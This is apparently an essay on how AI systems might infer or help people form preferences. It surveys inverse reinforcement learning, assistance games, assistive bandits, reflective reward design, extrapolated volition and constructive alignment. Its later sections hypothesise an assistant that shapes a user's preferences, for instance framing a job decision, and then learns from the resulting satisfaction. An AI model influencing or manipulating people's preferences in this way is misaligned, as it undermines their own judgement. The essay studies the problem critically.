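Evans and colleagues wrote a program that models many possible people who differ in what they like, what they believe, how strongly they discount delays and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then updates the probability of each. They gave it three walks, two of which ended at a donut shop and one at the café after a detour. The program estimated a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and attributed the detour to chance.

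Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. This fits the program's answer but is hardly different from an even split. Evans and colleagues admit that the field needs a standard other than human judges' inferences.

The program can correct only mistakes that its designers have thought of. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that there is a more basic problem. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose someone can go to a café or a donut shop, and goes to the donut shop every day.

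| Explanation | Value of the café | Value of donuts | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers donuts | 0 | 1 | Picks the more valuable option |
| Prefers the café but misjudges | 1 | 0 | Mistakes each option for the other |
| Has no preference | 0 | 0 | Goes to the donut shop out of habit |

All three explanations predict donuts every day, so watching for another year won't help. If you told the person which place is which and they then went to the café, you would probably conclude that they had been confused, but someone who wanted donuts and became confused only on hearing the truth would go there too. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including this one, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

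Choosing the simplest explanation may not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complicated an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. If you reverse all the person's values, and also make the planner seek what it would have avoided, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. So "wants this and pursues it" is about as simple as "wants the opposite and pursues it backwards". A program that lists what the person does and gives them no preferences is probably shorter than any realistic account of their desires and biases. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, because a program's length depends on the programming language.

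The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that behaviour alone can't supply. Asking the person doesn't avoid this, because an answer is behaviour too. If Alice says she wishes she had gone to the café, the observer has to assume that people who say such things calmly usually know what they want. Nearly everyone makes this assumption, and it seems a good one, but the experiments on self-knowledge suggest it holds much better for some questions than others.

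An AI can predict your next choice equally well by learning what you want or by learning the mistakes you keep making, so accurate predictions don't show that it knows what you want. The difference matters when it acts for you, since you might want it to book the café you prefer rather than the one you usually choose by mistake.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests narrowing the possibilities by assuming that people make good use of limited time and memory. Such people might use a shortcut that sometimes misleads them, but they would be unlikely to mistake every option for its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann think this assumption could in theory explain many biases, but that applying it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

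### Machines that stay uncertain

An AI system can help you while it is still uncertain what you want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act together and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities as the human acts. Because the reward is shared, both benefit when the robot learns what the human wants, so the human has a reason to teach it.

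The value to an AI of staying uncertain about what a person wants depends on how well that person knows. Suppose a robot has to rent one of two homes for you. It is 70 per cent sure that you would prefer the quiet one, and it scores 1 if it picks the home you prefer and 0 if it doesn't. If it picks the quiet home without asking, its expected score is 0.70. It could also ask you, but the interruption would lower its score by 0.10.

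- If you always know which home you prefer, asking is worth 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, so the robot should ask.
- If your answer is right only three times in four, asking is worth at most 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, so the robot should not ask.

A robot that wrongly assumed you knew what you wanted would ask you, expecting 0.90, but get 0.65. It would also stop considering the other home once you answered, even though there would still be a fair chance that you were wrong.

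Later research has made assistance games much easier to solve but has mostly kept the assumption that the human knows the goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, greatly sped up the calculation by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method also allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational, but those humans still know their goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the human's actions still depend on knowing the true one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that only the human knows the objective. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preference change from one round to the next, but in each round the human knows their private preference and acts on it.

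### People who are still finding out

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) is an exception, since the human doesn't know the reward at first. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a player can learn only by playing. Each round has three steps.

1. The human asks for an option, based on how earlier ones turned out.
2. The robot sees the request and selects an option, which may be a different one.
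3. The human finds out how good that option was. The robot doesn't.

Suppose you enjoy lunch at your usual café half the time, and would enjoy lunch at a new one 70 per cent of the time. You try the new café once, happen to have a bad meal, and go back to asking for the usual one. A robot that gives you whatever you have requested most often will treat this as a settled preference, and you will go on having, on average, one fewer enjoyable lunch in every five.

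Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can be permanent. If a person knows what they want and slips only occasionally, the same robot's expected total loss stays finite however long they play. But if the person is learning and always asks for whatever has gone best so far, the robot and the person can get stuck on the worse option.

A robot designed for people who are still learning what they like can avoid this. It occasionally picks each option regardless of what you ask for, but less often over time. Otherwise, it gives you the option you have requested most. As long as you ask for the option with the best record more often than any other, the two of you will eventually pick the best one almost every time. The robot helps by giving you experiences you wouldn't have sought out, not by knowing your preferences better than you do.

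The people who are best at learning on their own aren't always the easiest to help. It seems that a robot can sometimes learn more from a person's reactions than from their conclusions. Someone who returns to a café after a good meal and switches after a bad one would eat at the better of the two cafés above only 62.5 per cent of the time, however long they went on. But the robot can tell from each request exactly how the last meal went, so it can keep a record for both cafés. Chan and colleagues prove that, when each result is either good or bad, a robot can help this person do as well as the best possible learner.

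This works only if you judge each meal correctly and can try the options many times. You can't take a job a hundred times to find out how much you like it, and you probably wouldn't let a robot resign for you as an experiment. The model also assumes that each option has a fixed value that you gradually discover. If eating at the new café changes your tastes, the robot's trials alter your preferences as well as giving you information about them.

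*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) is a later extension in which the robot can directly observe how much each option's rewards vary. The paper describes this as a step towards studying more complex human behaviour.

### Conversations that help people reflect

If people form some preferences by thinking about them, a system could help them think. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built such a system and tested it with 30 students and others at the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm where several characters picked apples, and decided whether one of the characters was behaving respectfully.

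1. The person commented on a few varied examples and explained why each was respectful or not.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others they might consider.
3. The person said whether those features mattered, and could go back and revise their comments.
4. The system found a case it was unsure about and asked for another explanation.
5. A language model read the whole conversation and judged new cases on the person's behalf.

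Afterwards, people labelled 50 cases themselves. Blair and colleagues compared the full system with a version that was given examples and explanations but didn't discuss the features. After adjusting for how common each label was, the full system matched people's labels 68 per cent of the time, and the other version matched them 59 per cent of the time. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable crash, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent.

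Much of the benefit seems to come from treating people individually. The 21 people in the farm study used twelve different features to recognise respect, and only one pair used exactly the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels together was right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But the conversation wasn't always the best way to learn about one person. In the car study, networks that each learned from one person's 30 labels were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the system, which used six examples per person.

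It is harder to say whether reflection produced the improvement. The version with discussion also had more text to work from, and people may have told it things they already knew. Only 7 of the 21 people in the farm study and 1 of the 9 in the car study went back to revise their comments. A better comparison would ask the other group equally long questions that didn't encourage them to reconsider.

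The timing also matters, because people labelled the test cases after the conversation. In interviews, several said the system's suggestions had led them to change their definition of respect. If the system suggests that a respectful character clears the rubbish before picking apples, and you adopt this idea, it will predict your later labels better partly because it supplied the idea. Blair and colleagues see such changes as people refining their values, which may be right. To check, the system could suggest different features to different people at random. If their definitions then differed according to the suggestions they received, the system would be influencing what it was meant to learn.

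### What people would want after ideal reflection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very capable AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would not have to rely on real conversations, which are always short and one-sided in some way. People would need almost no self-knowledge now, because the AI would work out what they would conclude.

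The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, that the many ways to idealise a person may lead to different values. Choosing one way may then require the kind of judgement that the idealisation was supposed to supply.

The choice between your present job and a gamble on a better one shows the difficulty. Suppose one improved version of you has spent a year talking to people who lost their jobs, and puts your indifference point at 0.75. Another has spent the year in the job you most want, and puts it at 0.62. Both know more than you do. You could imagine a version who had done both, but that version's answer might depend on which year came first. This is plausible, since a single opposing argument changed many people's answers to Allais's problem.

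A defender can reply that the AI doesn't have to choose between the two versions. Both would turn down a gamble at 0.55 and accept one at 0.85, so the AI could act where they agree and leave the cases in between to you. I think this is a good reply for many decisions, but it helps least in the cases where you were unsure to begin with. The AI would also have to predict what you would conclude, and no one can carry out the ideal reflection to check the prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that your past behaviour fits many accounts of what you want, so the prediction would rest on the developer's assumptions about you.

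### When the system shapes the answer

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object to treating preferences as fixed targets. They argue that preferences have layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, that these change over time, and that people construct them partly through the tools they use. In the research they review, making a choice most often changes people's preferences when those preferences are initially weak or uncertain. If so, the people who most need help finding out what they want are also the easiest to influence.

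Suppose your indifference point could reasonably be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80, and a careers assistant finds you a 0.70 chance of the better job. You may accept if it talks mainly about the new office, or refuse if it talks mainly about your mortgage, and in either case you may later say you are glad. An assistant that learns from your satisfaction would count both conversations as successes, even though they led to opposite decisions.

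Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious rule from Carroll and colleagues, who model preferences that change in response to a system's actions. Under the rule, the system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference it considers. Doing nothing always passes this test, and often few other actions do. If doing nothing means that you keep your present job, the careers assistant could recommend the gamble only at 0.80 or above. The rule would therefore favor the most cautious preferences you might have, even though it sounds neutral.

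Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how a system may influence people. One of their limits is *reflective endorsement*, which requires that you still approve of what happened when you look back on it with the preferences you end up with. On its own, this would reward a system for changing you into someone who approves, so they add other limits, such as on manipulation and on conflict between your momentary wants and your lasting values. Each limit needs a numerical threshold, but they only sketch the problem and don't provide a way to calculate the thresholds.

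Someone who favours satisfying preferences could reply that much of this influence is just information. If you forgot the mortgage, an assistant that reminds you of it helps you apply the preferences you already have. Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is normal and not always bad, so the dispute is about what makes it acceptable. You can't always decide this by asking which preferences the influence serves, because the influence may have created some of them.

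### Relying on more than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences shouldn't be the basic target. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a single score can't represent someone who has no settled way of trading one value against another. They propose that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate them. For example, a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant.

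This would help with the flight from Melbourne. A good travel agent checks before buying a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, even if the customer hasn't mentioned layovers. The standard doesn't depend on people working out their preferences first, so it protects those who haven't.

The agent still has to find out how much you would pay to avoid the layover. An assistant's role can determine when it should ask and how carefully it should treat the answer, but not what the answer is. The people who negotiate the standards also have to know what they want from an assistant, and they may be just as unsure. And someone who wants to keep preferences as the target can say that good standards matter because people would prefer assistants that follow them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would presumably answer that people can give reasons for such standards, and that these reasons justify the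 standards, rather than the fact that people prefer them.

Sometimes a person doesn't yet have a preference for the assistant to discover. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of choosing a holiday in either Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. You may prefer neither, and a slightly lower price may not change that. An AI agent that adds up weighted scores will still pick a winner or call the two cities equal. An agent that only rules out options that are worse in every respect will keep both cities, but it would also keep two that you liked equally. Wang argues that agents designed to optimise therefore can't recognise such hard choices. Drago and colleagues propose systems that learn from people who say they can't compare two options. Wang's claim may be too strong for these systems, but the people they learn from still have to recognise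 the difference between being unable to compare two options and liking them equally.

Even an agent that recognised a hard choice might not be the right one to settle it. People often settle hard choices by deliberating until they have a preference, which can mean deciding what to care about more. Wang points out that an agent could do the same only if it were free to change its own objectives. You might be happy for it to toss a coin over a weekend in Lisbon. With the job, though, it would be deciding how much your security matters compared with your ambitions. You might reasonably want to decide that yourself, even if you would take longer and remain less sure of the answer.
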